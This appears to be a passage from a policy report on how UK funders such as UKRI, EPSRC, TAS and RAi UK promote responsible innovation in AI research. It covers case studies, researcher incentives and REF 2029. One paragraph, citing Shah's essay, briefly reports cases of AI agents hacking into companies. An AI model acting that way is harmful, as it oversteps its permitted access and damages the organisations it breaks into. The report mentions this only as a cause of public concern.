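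UKRI later funded the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme, on robots and software that act with little human control. TAS funded short projects and set firmer rules than UKRI's standard form does. *Implementing responsible innovation* (Stahl, Portillo and colleagues, 2024) reports that applicants had to write a section on responsible innovation and develop their proposals with people from outside the university, often from companies. The programme also funded research on how to practise responsible innovation. *From episteme to techne* (Leonard and Tochia, 2022) draws on notes from fieldwork on industrial cleaning robots to argue that researchers should treat the AREA framework as a craft and adjust their methods as they go.

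Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), led from the University of Southampton, runs from 2023 to 2028. It started with £31 million, and UKRI had committed another £4 million by May 2024, according to the University of Southampton's *£12million for UK projects to address challenge of rapid AI advances* (2024). Its first large projects covered health and social care, law enforcement and financial services. By the end of 2024 the programme had put over £17 million into projects, according to RAi UK's *Vision to Reality* (2024).

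In its guidance for the large projects, RAi UK said it was particularly interested in teams that "co-create research with industry and the public". This is only a preference, so a strong team could presumably still win funding without involving the public. RAi UK does require every project to name someone to lead on responsible innovation. The programme also employs its own lead and coordinator, who offer workshops and a toolkit.

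RAi UK (2025) reports that it has engaged 236 companies, 108 universities, 37 non-governmental organisations and 35 government agencies. More than half of these are companies, which outnumber non-governmental organisations by six to one. The list has no entry for members of the public, although one of the programme's projects, Public Voices in AI, is about including them. RAi UK's researchers had also recorded 432 engagement activities and 36 influences on policy by August 2025, but the summary gives no figure for research decisions that changed.

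UKRI published its AI strategy in February 2026. Its AI funding that year included 20 Turing AI Fellows, who will work on subjects from personalised medicine to nuclear safety, and a call for projects that apply AI in science and engineering. It also included the £10 million call on how AI systems work, which did not require applicants to involve anyone outside the team. RAi UK's preference for working with the public has therefore not become a general rule in UKRI's AI funding.

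### The chatbot that gave people no options

The best-documented change comes from a two-year EPSRC project on trust in online platforms. Many websites use algorithms to recommend products, sort information or select job applicants, and users rarely know how these algorithms reach their results. The team wanted to find out why people trust or distrust such platforms. It also planned two tools, one for trying out and criticising algorithms and a "mediation tool" for starting a dialogue between users and a platform.

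*Navigating the labyrinth of RI through a practical application* (Zhao, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team used the AREA framework. Each partner group had a responsible innovation lead, who kept a monthly log of what the group had anticipated, reflected on, discussed with outsiders and acted on. The leads then went through their logs in an hour-long call with a colleague who had more than five years' experience of responsible innovation. The team settled on this format at the third attempt. It recorded seven of the calls between September 2019 and January 2021 and analysed the transcripts.

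The project had an advisory group of volunteers from outside the team. The researchers deliberately included people aged 16 to 25 and people over 65, because designers often leave both groups out.

The engineers had chosen a chatbot as the starting point for the mediation tool. When members of the advisory group saw the planned scenarios, they found no mediation in them. The platform requested something from the user and gave a reason, but the researcher who worked with the group said it was "not letting you get in any options".

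This was reported at the December 2019 call, where the project's responsible innovation lead suggested discussing it at the next full project meeting. After wider discussions, the team dropped the chatbot-style interface, which most stakeholders distrusted. It switched to a "human-in-the-loop" design, in which users contribute more while the AI system is working.

Few UK studies trace a concern this clearly from the people who raised it to the decision it changed. It helped that the tool was still an early prototype and that the researcher who had listened to the advisory group had a monthly call with the researcher building it.

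The team also changed its test case, an imaginary recruitment website. The technical researcher, who had no experience of responsible innovation, worried that the website would display personal characteristics that recruiters may not legally ask about, and this concern had held up the work for some time. After talking to colleagues who knew more about law and design, the technical team revised the scenario and avoided creating fictional job applicants who might raise further legal problems. Stakeholders played no part in this decision, and an ordinary legal review might have led to the same result.

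The team could design a tool that gave people options, but it could not make a real platform offer those options, and Zhao and colleagues do not report that any platform adopted the tool. Abandoning the mediation tool would also have been difficult, since two of the project's four work packages were devoted to it. And the researchers had to balance what users wanted against the need to produce new computer science theory, which was part of the reason for the grant.

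The team was also unsure how far the calls had influenced colleagues who did not attend them. One researcher said in the final call that this was "quite difficult for us to measure", and wanted to use each meeting to check whether people had done what they promised at the previous one.

It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to the AREA framework. The advisory group was there to make the project sensitive to users, and a good design team that had never heard of AREA might have set one up too. Zhao and colleagues were also studying their own project, though their recordings are better evidence than most because they date from the time of the decision. The group was reacting to a chatbot in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out, and people who now use chatbots every day might respond differently.

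### Tolerant shoppers and children's posts

In the consumer survey project, responsible innovation affected the choice of research question as well as the methods. *Responsible research and innovation in practice* (Chen, Nichele and colleagues, 2022) describes a new kind of questionnaire that people answer by circling part of a scale. Someone who is sure how sweet they like their cereal draws a small circle, while someone who would be happy with a range draws a wide one. A company could use the answers to find the recipe that suits the most customers.

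The funder had asked applicants to explain their approach to responsible innovation, so the researchers discussed who might lose from the method before they had settled on their questions. They realised that it might disadvantage easy-going customers, an effect they called "tolerance penalisation". For example, if men tend to draw smaller circles than women, a company that follows the data will give men a cereal close to their favourite and women one they merely tolerate.

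Chen and colleagues devoted one of the project's three work packages to privacy, fairness and whether consumers would find the method acceptable. They also added four questions to their consumer survey and publicly committed in advance to looking for differences between demographic groups. They think they would have missed the fairness issue if they had fixed the topic first.

The team also changed how it conducted the research. It held a workshop with another research group, using the Moral-IT cards to list the project's risks and possible safeguards. Afterwards, the team agreed not to identify participants from industry and to let them delete anything they liked from the transcripts. This went further than the team had promised in its ethics application and risked losing useful data.

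Chen and colleagues call these two uses of responsible innovation a "research driver" and a "research safeguard". They report that the workshop took much of the whole team's time and that a representative sample of UK adults was expensive. They suspect that the safeguards made companies more willing to talk openly, but could not verify this.

Stahl and colleagues studied this project too, or one with an identical passage in its proposal, so their account is not independent confirmation. They also followed a TAS project developing software to help moderators of an online mental health forum find posts about bullying, self-harm and drugs. A counselling company supplied the posts. The project involved the company's moderators from the start and planned focus groups with forum users.

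Stahl and colleagues interviewed the forum team, ran a card workshop and then sent the team a list of questions. One question was about posts by children under 13, which required parental consent to use. The team and the company decided to leave these posts out. This solved the consent problem, but the software may also have learned less about how younger children describe distress, and they are among the people a moderator would most want to protect.

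Despite this decision, Stahl and colleagues write that their work had "little immediate impact" on the two projects. Perhaps they thought the research ethics committee would have raised consent anyway. They had also concentrated on helping the teams reflect, and had not helped them engage with stakeholders.

| Project | What the team changed | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in online platforms | Replaced the chatbot-style interface | Views of the advisory group |
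| Trust in online platforms | Rewrote the recruitment scenario | A technical researcher's legal concerns |
| Consumer surveys | Added work on privacy and fairness | The funder's question to applicants |
| Consumer surveys | Let industry participants delete parts of transcripts | The team's workshop on risks |
| Forum moderation | Left out posts by children under 13 | Questions from responsible innovation researchers |

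Only the change to the chatbot began with stakeholders. In the other cases, researchers thought of the problem themselves or someone from the research world asked them about it. This suggests that "anticipate" and "reflect" can change a project without much "engage", although nobody knows what the teams would have learned by asking more people. The extra work on fairness also supports the use of application forms, since a question on a form can change what researchers study if they read it before choosing their topic.

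### What a programme can do for a short project

Alongside the two case studies, Stahl and colleagues interviewed 14 people between July and September 2021. Most were research fellows, and the rest included senior academics, a PhD student and a researcher at a partner organisation. They worked in TAS or in a linked digital research hub that EPSRC had funded since 2009. All but two worked on short projects, which typically lasted 12 months.

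Many of the interviewees found the expectations of funders and universities vague and remote from their daily work. One had written a proposal using only what was available online, and admitted, "I had to guess what it was". Interviewees often got more practical help from their research programme than from their university.

Stahl and colleagues conclude that programmes, departments and research groups have a crucial influence on how researchers interpret responsible innovation. They call this the "meso-level", between the single project and the university or funder. Programme staff know their subject better than a university's central office does, and a programme lasts longer than a project. Staff can explain what the policy means in a particular field, provide suitable training, and pay for discussions before a project starts and after it ends.

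A programme can also keep in touch with stakeholders. A 12-month project that must find and get to know a patient group may have little time left to act on the group's advice, whereas a programme can introduce each new project to a group it already works with. One interviewee in digital health said that a patient and public group had changed their project's direction, and that this would not have happened without a responsible innovation approach. The interviewee did not say what the new direction was.

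The argument is plausible, but the study could not test it properly. Both programmes already required responsible innovation, so there were no projects without that support to compare against. The two case-study teams had volunteered, and some of the researchers being studied were also co-authors.

RAi UK adopted some of the study's lessons, including a named lead in every project. The TAS approach has also spread through imitation. One RAi UK project, on uses of AI in health and cultural heritage, says it followed the TAS hub in building responsible innovation into the core of its activities.

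Time remained a problem under the new arrangements. Between November 2024 and April 2025, RAi UK asked the teams on seven of its short projects to write 200 to 300 words each on their experience of responsible innovation or of equality and diversity. Portillo summarises the replies in *Reflecting on RAi UK Impact Accelerator project's Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI)*. Most teams relied mainly on co-designing with stakeholders. Some had part-time researchers or partners overseas, and some had not set aside time for regular discussion. The team on a project about equality in AI found it easier to apply the principles to other people's work than to their own.

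According to Portillo, the main principles that most projects applied were to anticipate, reflect and engage, a list that omits "act". The replies include a few results, such as a policing project's decision to make its tools usable by colour-blind people. This was worth doing, but a routine accessibility check would have led to the same decision. Teams writing a few hundred words for the programme that funds them are also unlikely to dwell on what went wrong.

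### A survey of 3,287 projects

Case studies of enthusiastic teams are weak evidence about the thousands of other researchers who now use AI. Chen, Acur and colleagues (2026) examined 3,287 AI-related social science projects with UKRI funding to see which AI methods the projects used, how these had changed over time, and how far concerns about responsible AI had kept pace. They wrote their report, *Shaping responsible innovation through AI*, for the Innovation Research Caucus, which UKRI's social science council funds.

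Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, is still the most common approach, and older statistical methods remain important. Software that analyses language is spreading quickly. More recently, foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, have also begun to spread quickly. Many of these projects probably use AI as a tool to study something else, so their researchers may not think of themselves as working on AI.

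Concerns about responsible AI have become more visible, particularly privacy and security, governance, transparency, trust, fairness and ethics. But they are "unevenly embedded" across the projects, so researchers who use AI have not necessarily dealt with them. The report's summary does not list stakeholder engagement among these concerns, and a team could deal with several of them, such as privacy, without consulting anyone. A survey of this size can find gaps across a whole field, but it is much less suited to finding out whether a particular team changed its plans, which took Zhao and colleagues more than a year of recorded meetings.

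A lack of skills may be part of the problem. Through interviews, consultations and workshops for *Developing AI skills in the UKRI-supported community*, Stanfield, Nelles and Vorley (2026) found gaps in people's ability to use AI responsibly and ethically, and in their general understanding of it.

Chen, Acur and colleagues propose that UKRI evaluate projects throughout against six principles: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusivity, responsiveness, transparency and equitability. The first four are almost exactly the dimensions in Stilgoe and colleagues' original framework. The return of "responsiveness" is welcome because it requires evaluators to consider what a team did with the views it heard. If a project used a language model to sort letters from benefit claimants, for example, an evaluator could ask whether claimants had a say in the categories (inclusivity) and whether the team changed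 any category as a result (responsiveness).

UKRI would need to decide how many projects to examine this closely. The National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025) puts the average competitive grant at about £0.5 million in 2022–23. UKRI systematically commissions evaluations only of projects and programmes that are unusual or worth more than £20 million. RAi UK is well above that threshold, so its evaluators could ask which research decisions changed. An ordinary project like those in the survey would need a cheaper check, such as a question in its final report.

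### Which AI research does the expectation cover?

UKRI's question on ethics and responsible innovation applies to anyone seeking a UKRI research grant, including a sociologist who uses AI to analyse interviews. EPSRC's framework applies to the researchers it funds, and RAi UK's extra rules apply only to its own projects. Scientists who want time on the public AI supercomputers also have to consider responsible innovation. A company that joins a UKRI-funded project, as the counselling company did, takes part in that project's plans, but those plans don't cover the company's other research.

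Companies such as OpenAI build the leading AI models and pay for the work themselves, so UKRI has no grant to attach conditions to. RAi UK's budget is also small. Its total over several years equals about 0.6% of what UKRI spent on research and innovation grants across all subjects in 2023–24 alone, which was £6.0 billion, excluding block grants to English universities.

The spread of foundation models makes this limit matter more. The team that gave up its chatbot was designing its own tool and could change it. A team that builds on a company's model can test it, restrict what it does or choose a different one, but cannot change the company's training data or methods. This is a version of Collingridge's problem, because by the time a university team asks stakeholders about the model, the company has already made many of the most important decisions.

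Publicly funded researchers can still influence companies indirectly. Some PhD students who learn about responsible innovation will go on to work in industry, and other researchers collaborate with companies. A RAi UK project has worked with Kainos, a software company, and is surveying other firms that sell or use AI to see whether its findings apply to them. Researchers can also try to change the law, which companies have to obey, whereas they can ignore a university's advice. RAi UK has responded to government consultations on copyright and AI, and one of its researchers gave evidence to Parliament's human rights committee in October 2025.

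Public concern about AI is largely about systems that UKRI does not fund. *Why AI will fail without the humanities and social sciences* (Shah, 2026), an essay that UKRI published, cites a survey in which 41% of the public said they were afraid of AI and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. Shah, who heads the British Academy, links this concern to recent cases of AI agents hacking into companies, and points to an incident that OpenAI reported. He compares it with the backlash against GM foods and wants the public to have a say in how AI develops. UKRI-funded teams that hold workshops on their own AI research can expect participants to raise similar incidents, and will often have to explain that nobody present has any control over the systems involved.

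## Why do researchers take it up or resist it?

Most of the AI teams that changed their projects had a funder that asked about responsible innovation or a colleague who knew how to practise it. Researchers with neither have much less reason to take it up. Consulting stakeholders does little for their careers, proposal reviewers mostly judge the technical work, and researchers can often satisfy a funder by describing ethics or outreach work they would have done anyway.

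Much of the evidence for these explanations comes from Owen and colleagues, who interviewed 11 EPSRC staff and 13 academics. They also held a workshop in March 2017 for 14 people from universities and funding bodies, and discussed their findings with EPSRC staff in two focus groups. All 13 academics had direct experience of responsible innovation, and some were clearly in favour of it. Much of the study's evidence about resistance is therefore second-hand, from people who had seen it in colleagues. Researchers who reject responsible innovation might give different reasons.

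### Careers, reviewers and money

Interviewees said universities' criteria for recruitment, promotion and performance reviews give academics no incentive to practise responsible innovation. For junior researchers, it may even be a risk. A postdoctoral researcher on the heart sensor team who spends a month interviewing patients has a month less to work on papers, which the next employer will probably count.

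Interviewees found PhD students and postdoctoral researchers the most willing to take part, even though these researchers have the most to lose. Some senior academics were open to it too, but those with secure jobs and control over the research were often the most reluctant. One interviewee said that among senior academics "there's definitely the feeling this is a threat".

Peer review adds to the problem because reviewers usually work in the same field as the applicant and concentrate on technical excellence. At the time of the study, applicants had to describe the expected benefits of their research, but interviewees said nobody examined these claims critically. If a team promises that its sensor will keep people out of hospital, reviewers who build sensors are likely to agree. One interviewee thought many researchers consider innovation good or inevitable, and so never ask whether people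 want what they are making.

Some interviewees blamed scientific education, which they thought fixed people's habits from the first year of an undergraduate degree. The openness of PhD students is evidence against this. Habits may instead become fixed later, when researchers have a reputation and a research group to protect.

Money and expertise were also scarce. Research councils had once given universities dedicated funds for public engagement through the Beacons and Catalysts schemes, but interviewees saw nothing similar for responsible innovation. EPSRC's own staff felt they had too few resources for it. Some researchers agreed with the aims but "just couldn't imagine who to engage and how to do it". This last obstacle is the easiest to remove, because a colleague who knows a patient group can introduce them.

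Where responsible innovation took hold, it often depended on one or two people. One interviewee said that it "literally fell apart" at one organisation when the idea's senior advocate there left. Another thought it was strongest in EPSRC's computing programme because the programme's head believed in it, and expected difficulty if that person moved on. EPSRC's Special Interests Group, where academics had first argued for the idea, no longer existed by early 2018.

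### Old work under a new name

Researchers and universities also tend to treat responsible innovation as a new name for something they already do, such as research integrity, ethics approval, laboratory safety or outreach. The heart sensor team could list its consent forms, data protection plan and a school visit as responsible innovation without asking patients about the design. Another shortcut is to bring in a social scientist "to take care of it", as one interviewee put it.

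Relabelling makes it easier for organisations to adopt a policy formally while everyday work goes on as before, which organisational theorists call decoupling. Suppose the heart sensor team's university publishes a statement on responsible innovation, appoints a lead and runs a yearly workshop, but its promotion panel still judges staff by their papers and grants. The university and the team can both comply honestly even if the team only cites the statement in its proposal, sends a student to the workshop, and finalises the same sensor design on the date it had always planned.

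Universities are especially prone to decoupling because people expect them to protect independent scholarship, help the economy and run like efficient businesses all at once. Owen and colleagues argue that responsible innovation has mostly added to these demands without replacing any of them. They borrow the term "responsibility-overload" for the result. On this view, decoupling is often a way for busy people to cope rather than an attempt to deceive the funder.

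It can also be hard to distinguish from a slow start, since most policies exist on paper before anyone follows them. To tell the two apart, it helps to check whether anything the university or team cares about depends on the policy, such as a promotion, a budget or the date of a design decision.

### What helps it take hold

Public controversy encourages uptake, at least among funders. EPSRC adopted its policy after the row over GM crops, public concerns about synthetic biology and the dispute over SPICE had raised doubts about whether its existing rules were good enough. The government and funders also increasingly wanted research to have an impact outside universities, and in 2014 the national research assessment began to reward it. This helped advocates of responsible innovation make their case, because a researcher who promises benefits can reasonably be asked who else the work will affect.

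Controversy is much less useful for keeping a policy going, because it fades and threatens the funder more than the individual laboratory. Researchers respond more to conditions and money. Proposals that mentioned responsible innovation were concentrated in the few themes where EPSRC had pressed for it in well-funded calls.

A supportive university can also encourage researchers to take up responsible innovation. One interviewee's university had put it into its courses and found it "a selling point". Other interviewees thought it suited universities with a strong civic mission. Embedded colleagues can also help, as the resident philosopher and social scientists did at Bristol's synthetic biology centre, although they had little effect on scientists who were not already interested.

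Owen and colleagues also draw on Bercovitz and Feldman's research on how academics reacted when their universities began to promote technology transfer, the commercial use of research. Their reactions depended partly on their training, but local leaders and peers could change even habits that seemed fixed. If responsible innovation works the same way, a head of department who asks about it regularly may achieve more than a national policy.

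Nobody has separated the effects of these conditions, which often occur together. Synthetic biology has been much more controversial than quantum technology and has more recorded changes, but its public dialogue was also better timed.

### Four objections from researchers

Researchers who leave responsible innovation to others most often argue that basic research has no foreseeable use. EPSRC's policy already allows for this, so the difficulty is deciding which research qualifies.

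Two of UKRI's own success stories suggest that stakeholder engagement has more to offer some research projects than others. In its delivery plan for 2026–27, UKRI traces the self-driving vehicle company Oxa back to EPSRC-funded research that applied the mathematics of probability to robot navigation. The researchers could not have predicted the company, which now employs more than 300 people, but they could have guessed that vehicles might use their results. UKRI (2026), in its strategy for 2026 to 2031, also describes how Tom Gur solved a 28-year-old problem in theoretical computer science, laying foundations for cryptographic technologies such as blockchains. A citizens' jury could probably have added little to his proof.

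The objection is therefore reasonable for some theoretical work. It is weak when the proposal also promises benefits, because a researcher who can foresee those benefits can also consider who might lose from the work.

A second objection is that outside influence threatens academic freedom. One interviewee said that colleagues saw responsible innovation as "a political invasion", and Owen and colleagues quote the view that physics succeeds because it "only deals in facts of nature". Supporters reply that science has never been neutral, but this is too general to reassure researchers. A more practical reply is that funders already steer much of what researchers do. For 2026–27, UKRI has allocated £815 million to applicant-led research and £1.9 billion to government and societal priorities. Scientists who accept money for a government priority have already given up some freedom, and listening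 to stakeholders such as patients takes away little more.

The framework also gives stakeholders a say in research but no veto over it. But the objection is strong when a funder makes funding conditional on other people's views, as EPSRC did with SPICE. Some valuable research is unpopular, and a well-organised group could use such a condition to block it. Funders can reduce this risk by publishing the criteria in advance and reserving such conditions for work that could have serious consequences.

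Researchers who say engagement slows work down are right. Time was one of the reasons the SPICE team gave up its balloon test. Supporters argue that changes are easier to make early than late, and the trust project did drop its chatbot at the prototype stage. However, none of the studies compared similar projects with and without engagement to see which finished sooner, so the time saved by avoiding later mistakes is a guess, unlike the hours spent in workshops. For a 12-month project, the delay could easily outweigh the benefit unless somebody else has already built relationships with stakeholders.

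The last objection is to the paperwork. UKRI's *Improving the funding service*, a web page updated in September 2026, reports that applicants had complained about the funder's old system, in which "more information requests were added but none taken away". The answer on ethics and responsible innovation is short, but it is one of many that applicants have to write.

Forms can work, as they did for the consumer survey team, but only if applicants take them seriously. If applicants write the answer just before the deadline and it hardly affects their score, they are right to resent the question. It would be better to shorten the form by replacing several such questions with one that substantially affects the score.

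### The opposite criticism

Other critics think responsible innovation asks for too little. Van Oudheusden (2014), in *Where are the politics in responsible innovation?*, argued that supporters of responsible innovation gave a lot of attention to deliberation but too little to power and conflicting interests. When discussing how old practices get relabelled as responsible innovation, Owen and colleagues cite *Against the tide of depoliticisation*, an article on research governance by Hartley, Pearce and Taylor (2017). Depoliticisation means treating a political choice as a technical or administrative one.

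The heart sensor project illustrates this criticism. Patients on the advisory group can change the alarm, the battery and the rules about data, but they cannot decide that the £4 million should pay for more nurses, or that the government should stop expecting medical research to produce companies. A team can follow all of EPSRC's framework without affecting those decisions.

The interviews support the critics on this point. Many interviewees expected responsible innovation to meet resistance wherever it seemed to conflict with economic growth, which they saw as the government's overriding aim for research. One said that the Industrial Strategy of the time was "not creating a better world" and that nobody was embarrassed about this. Another described a high-level discussion at a university about its own responsibilities, where the feeling was that it was "not particularly desirable" for the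 institution to examine itself. Marris and Calvert met the same limit in synthetic biology, where they could rename a chapter of the national roadmap but could not open a discussion about whether growth should be the goal.

Owen and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the pursuit of growth as a powerful force against responsible innovation and acknowledge that a harsh reader could call the policy a failure. They reply that the approach is still "in the making" and that people are still working out what it means. They point out that the research councils' campaign for impact took about a decade and needed money, incentives, sustained leadership and eventually sanctions. Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten (2021) similarly chose *An unfinished journey?* as the title of their reflections on ten years of the European Commission's version.

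This is a fair reply to anyone who expected quick results, but it does not fully answer the political criticism. The impact campaign encouraged universities to do more of what ministers already wanted, whereas responsible innovation sometimes requires people to question those aims. More time will therefore not necessarily bring it the same success.

A better defence is that the framework does cover purposes, and that funders could apply it to their own decisions. Although a research council can't set national economic policy, it can hold a public dialogue before it chooses its themes. That would give people a say while the largest sums are still uncommitted.

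### What UKRI's new strategy says about engagement

In its strategy for 2026 to 2031, UKRI says it wants people across the country to "play a meaningful role in shaping research" and commits to supporting its own staff and the researchers it funds in involving the public. It promises to expand public engagement and to use Sciencewise dialogues and a national survey of attitudes to science to inform its operational priorities and long-term strategy. It also plans to strengthen responsible innovation in engineering biology, and lists "responsible and trustworthy AI" among its six priorities for AI.

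The first-year delivery plan puts more emphasis on persuasion. UKRI aims for a statistically significant rise in public confidence that investment in research can improve people's lives, and will pursue it through communications, including stories about local places. A campaign could meet that target without the public influencing any research. But the plan also gives dialogue a role in food policy, where UKRI is building on a public dialogue about ultra-processed foods. It also includes new training in responsible AI for small and medium-sized businesses.

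UKRI's *Our objectives and key results 2026-2027* (2026) lists the results for which its government department will hold it to account, and none concerns public engagement or responsible innovation. UKRI states that the list does not include everything it does, so the omission is not evidence that it is abandoning either. The omission may still affect priorities, because a manager who is short of time has a deadline for tracking spin-out companies but not for involving the public.

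The budget creates a similar imbalance. *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*, published in December 2025, divides most of UKRI's £38.6 billion for the next four years between three "buckets": curiosity-driven research, government and societal priorities, and support for innovative companies. It describes the new approach as putting outcomes before inputs, with a stronger focus on growth. Across the second and third buckets, UKRI wants at least £3 of additional investment for every £1 of public money, and applicants will have to state how much private investment they expect. A team with a numerical target for investment but none for engagement will naturally spend more time with investors.

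But an emphasis on outcomes could also help. UKRI plans to make more use of review stages to consider whether projects still deserve support, and it expects unsuccessful projects in its £500 million programme for the government's missions to stop early. These reviews resemble the stage gate that EPSRC used for SPICE, and UKRI could use them to check on engagement, though it has not announced plans to.

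By 2031, UKRI also wants to cut the median time from application to decision from 195 days to 90 for applicant-led research, and from 127 days to 60 for targeted calls. In October 2026 it began bringing together eight measures for assessing grants, including wider use of peer review by fellow applicants and a trial in which UKRI staff screen out some applications. Its announcement does not mention public engagement or responsible innovation, but individual calls can still include them.

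Some of these measures may make engagement easier. A team that talks to patients while writing its proposal now typically waits more than six months for a funding decision, and a faster decision would help the team keep in touch with those patients. UKRI also intends to fund larger and longer projects on government priorities, which would give teams more time to act on what they hear.

UKRI says it will ask applicants only for information it needs, when it needs it. The questions it made mandatory in May 2026 still cover responsible innovation.

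Research security is the other growing demand. UKRI promises "visible leadership" on the subject, a culture of "responsible security" and training for its staff. Security and responsible innovation overlap, because both require researchers to think about how someone might misuse their work. They can also conflict, because security often means limiting who can see the research, whereas engagement depends on showing it to outsiders early. If the heart sensor used a component with military applications, the team might have a good reason not to demonstrate it at a public workshop.

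A university office with only one afternoon for training will probably spend it on security rather than engagement, because security can delay an award. UKRI does not present security as a substitute for engagement, but it uses the word "responsible" for security too, so a course on export controls could more easily pass for one on responsible innovation.

### Scores and protected money

Owen and colleagues concluded that EPSRC had relied mainly on persuasion and training, and that it also needed firmer rules. Reviewers could, for example, give engagement its own score when they assess proposals. This would be easy to arrange under UKRI's trial of weighted criteria, which is meant to balance excellence against the aims of each call. If engagement counted for 10 marks out of 100, it could decide a close competition but couldn't make up for poor science. A team with 85 marks for everything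 else and 2 for engagement would lose to a team with 80 and 9.

The drawback of scoring engagement plans is that reviewers would be judging promises. Generative AI can now help applicants write a convincing plan in minutes, even if they don't intend to change anything. Scoring would therefore need a follow-up, such as a mid-grant review where the team shows which decisions it kept open and what it decided. It would also need at least one reviewer who can recognise good engagement.

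Ring-fenced money would stop engagement from competing with salaries and equipment, and it could pay for staff whose careers depend on engagement instead of suffering from it. But money alone could lead to well-run workshops that nobody in the laboratory attends. Funders could guard against this by releasing part of the research budget only after the team has responded to what participants said.

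Owen and colleagues also recommend leadership programmes, and doctoral training that supervisors actively support. These would take longer to work, but they would make responsible innovation depend less on a few committed people.

### Does the REF reward engagement?

Owen and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is to change the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national assessment that determines how about £2 billion a year of public research funding is divided among universities. They want the REF to assess how far strategic research has included anticipation, reflection and deliberation, and what difference this made. Universities watch the REF closely, so even a small change to it could affect promotions and recruitment.

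The next assessment, REF 2029, moves only slightly in this direction. The main guidance, REF 2029 (2025), which the organisers finalised in November 2026, gives 55% of the weight to research outputs such as papers, 20% to the research environment, and 25% to "Engagement and Impact". The last of these used to be called "impact", and the new name suggests that panels will now assess engagement as well. But universities will still submit impact case studies, which describe the effects of research outside academia.

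According to Ulster University, the REF organisers dropped a proposal for a separate statement on engagement and impact from each discipline. REF 2029 (2025) explains that they wanted to limit change, so they kept the existing template and added no compulsory section. Universities may describe their engagement and "responsible practices" in a case study, and the organisers explicitly welcome this. In earlier rounds, some departments held back potentially excellent examples because the template did not ask for such details.

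That encouragement may have some effect. NCCPE (2026), the national centre that supports universities' public engagement, found that about half of the case studies in earlier assessments featured such engagement, even though some feared that panels would mark it down. Duncan and Manners (2026), in *REF2029 really is different*, see the new guidance as an opportunity to make engagement visible as part of excellent research. They direct the centre, so they have an interest in universities taking that view.

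The REF still rewards something different from what Owen and colleagues proposed. Suppose the heart sensor team changes its design because patients object to the alarm. The change itself earns no credit, because a case study has to show an effect beyond academia. If the new alarm later spares patients unnecessary trips to hospital, the university can submit that benefit and explain how the patients contributed. The definition of impact includes preventing harm, so in principle a university could also get credit for research that helped keep a dangerous product off the market.

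Few researchers will feel much pressure from this. Under the guidance published in December 2025, a department with 100 full-time staff submits only six case studies. It chooses its strongest examples, which do not have to be typical of its research. Submissions are due in November 2028, and the results will not affect funding until the 2030–31 academic year.
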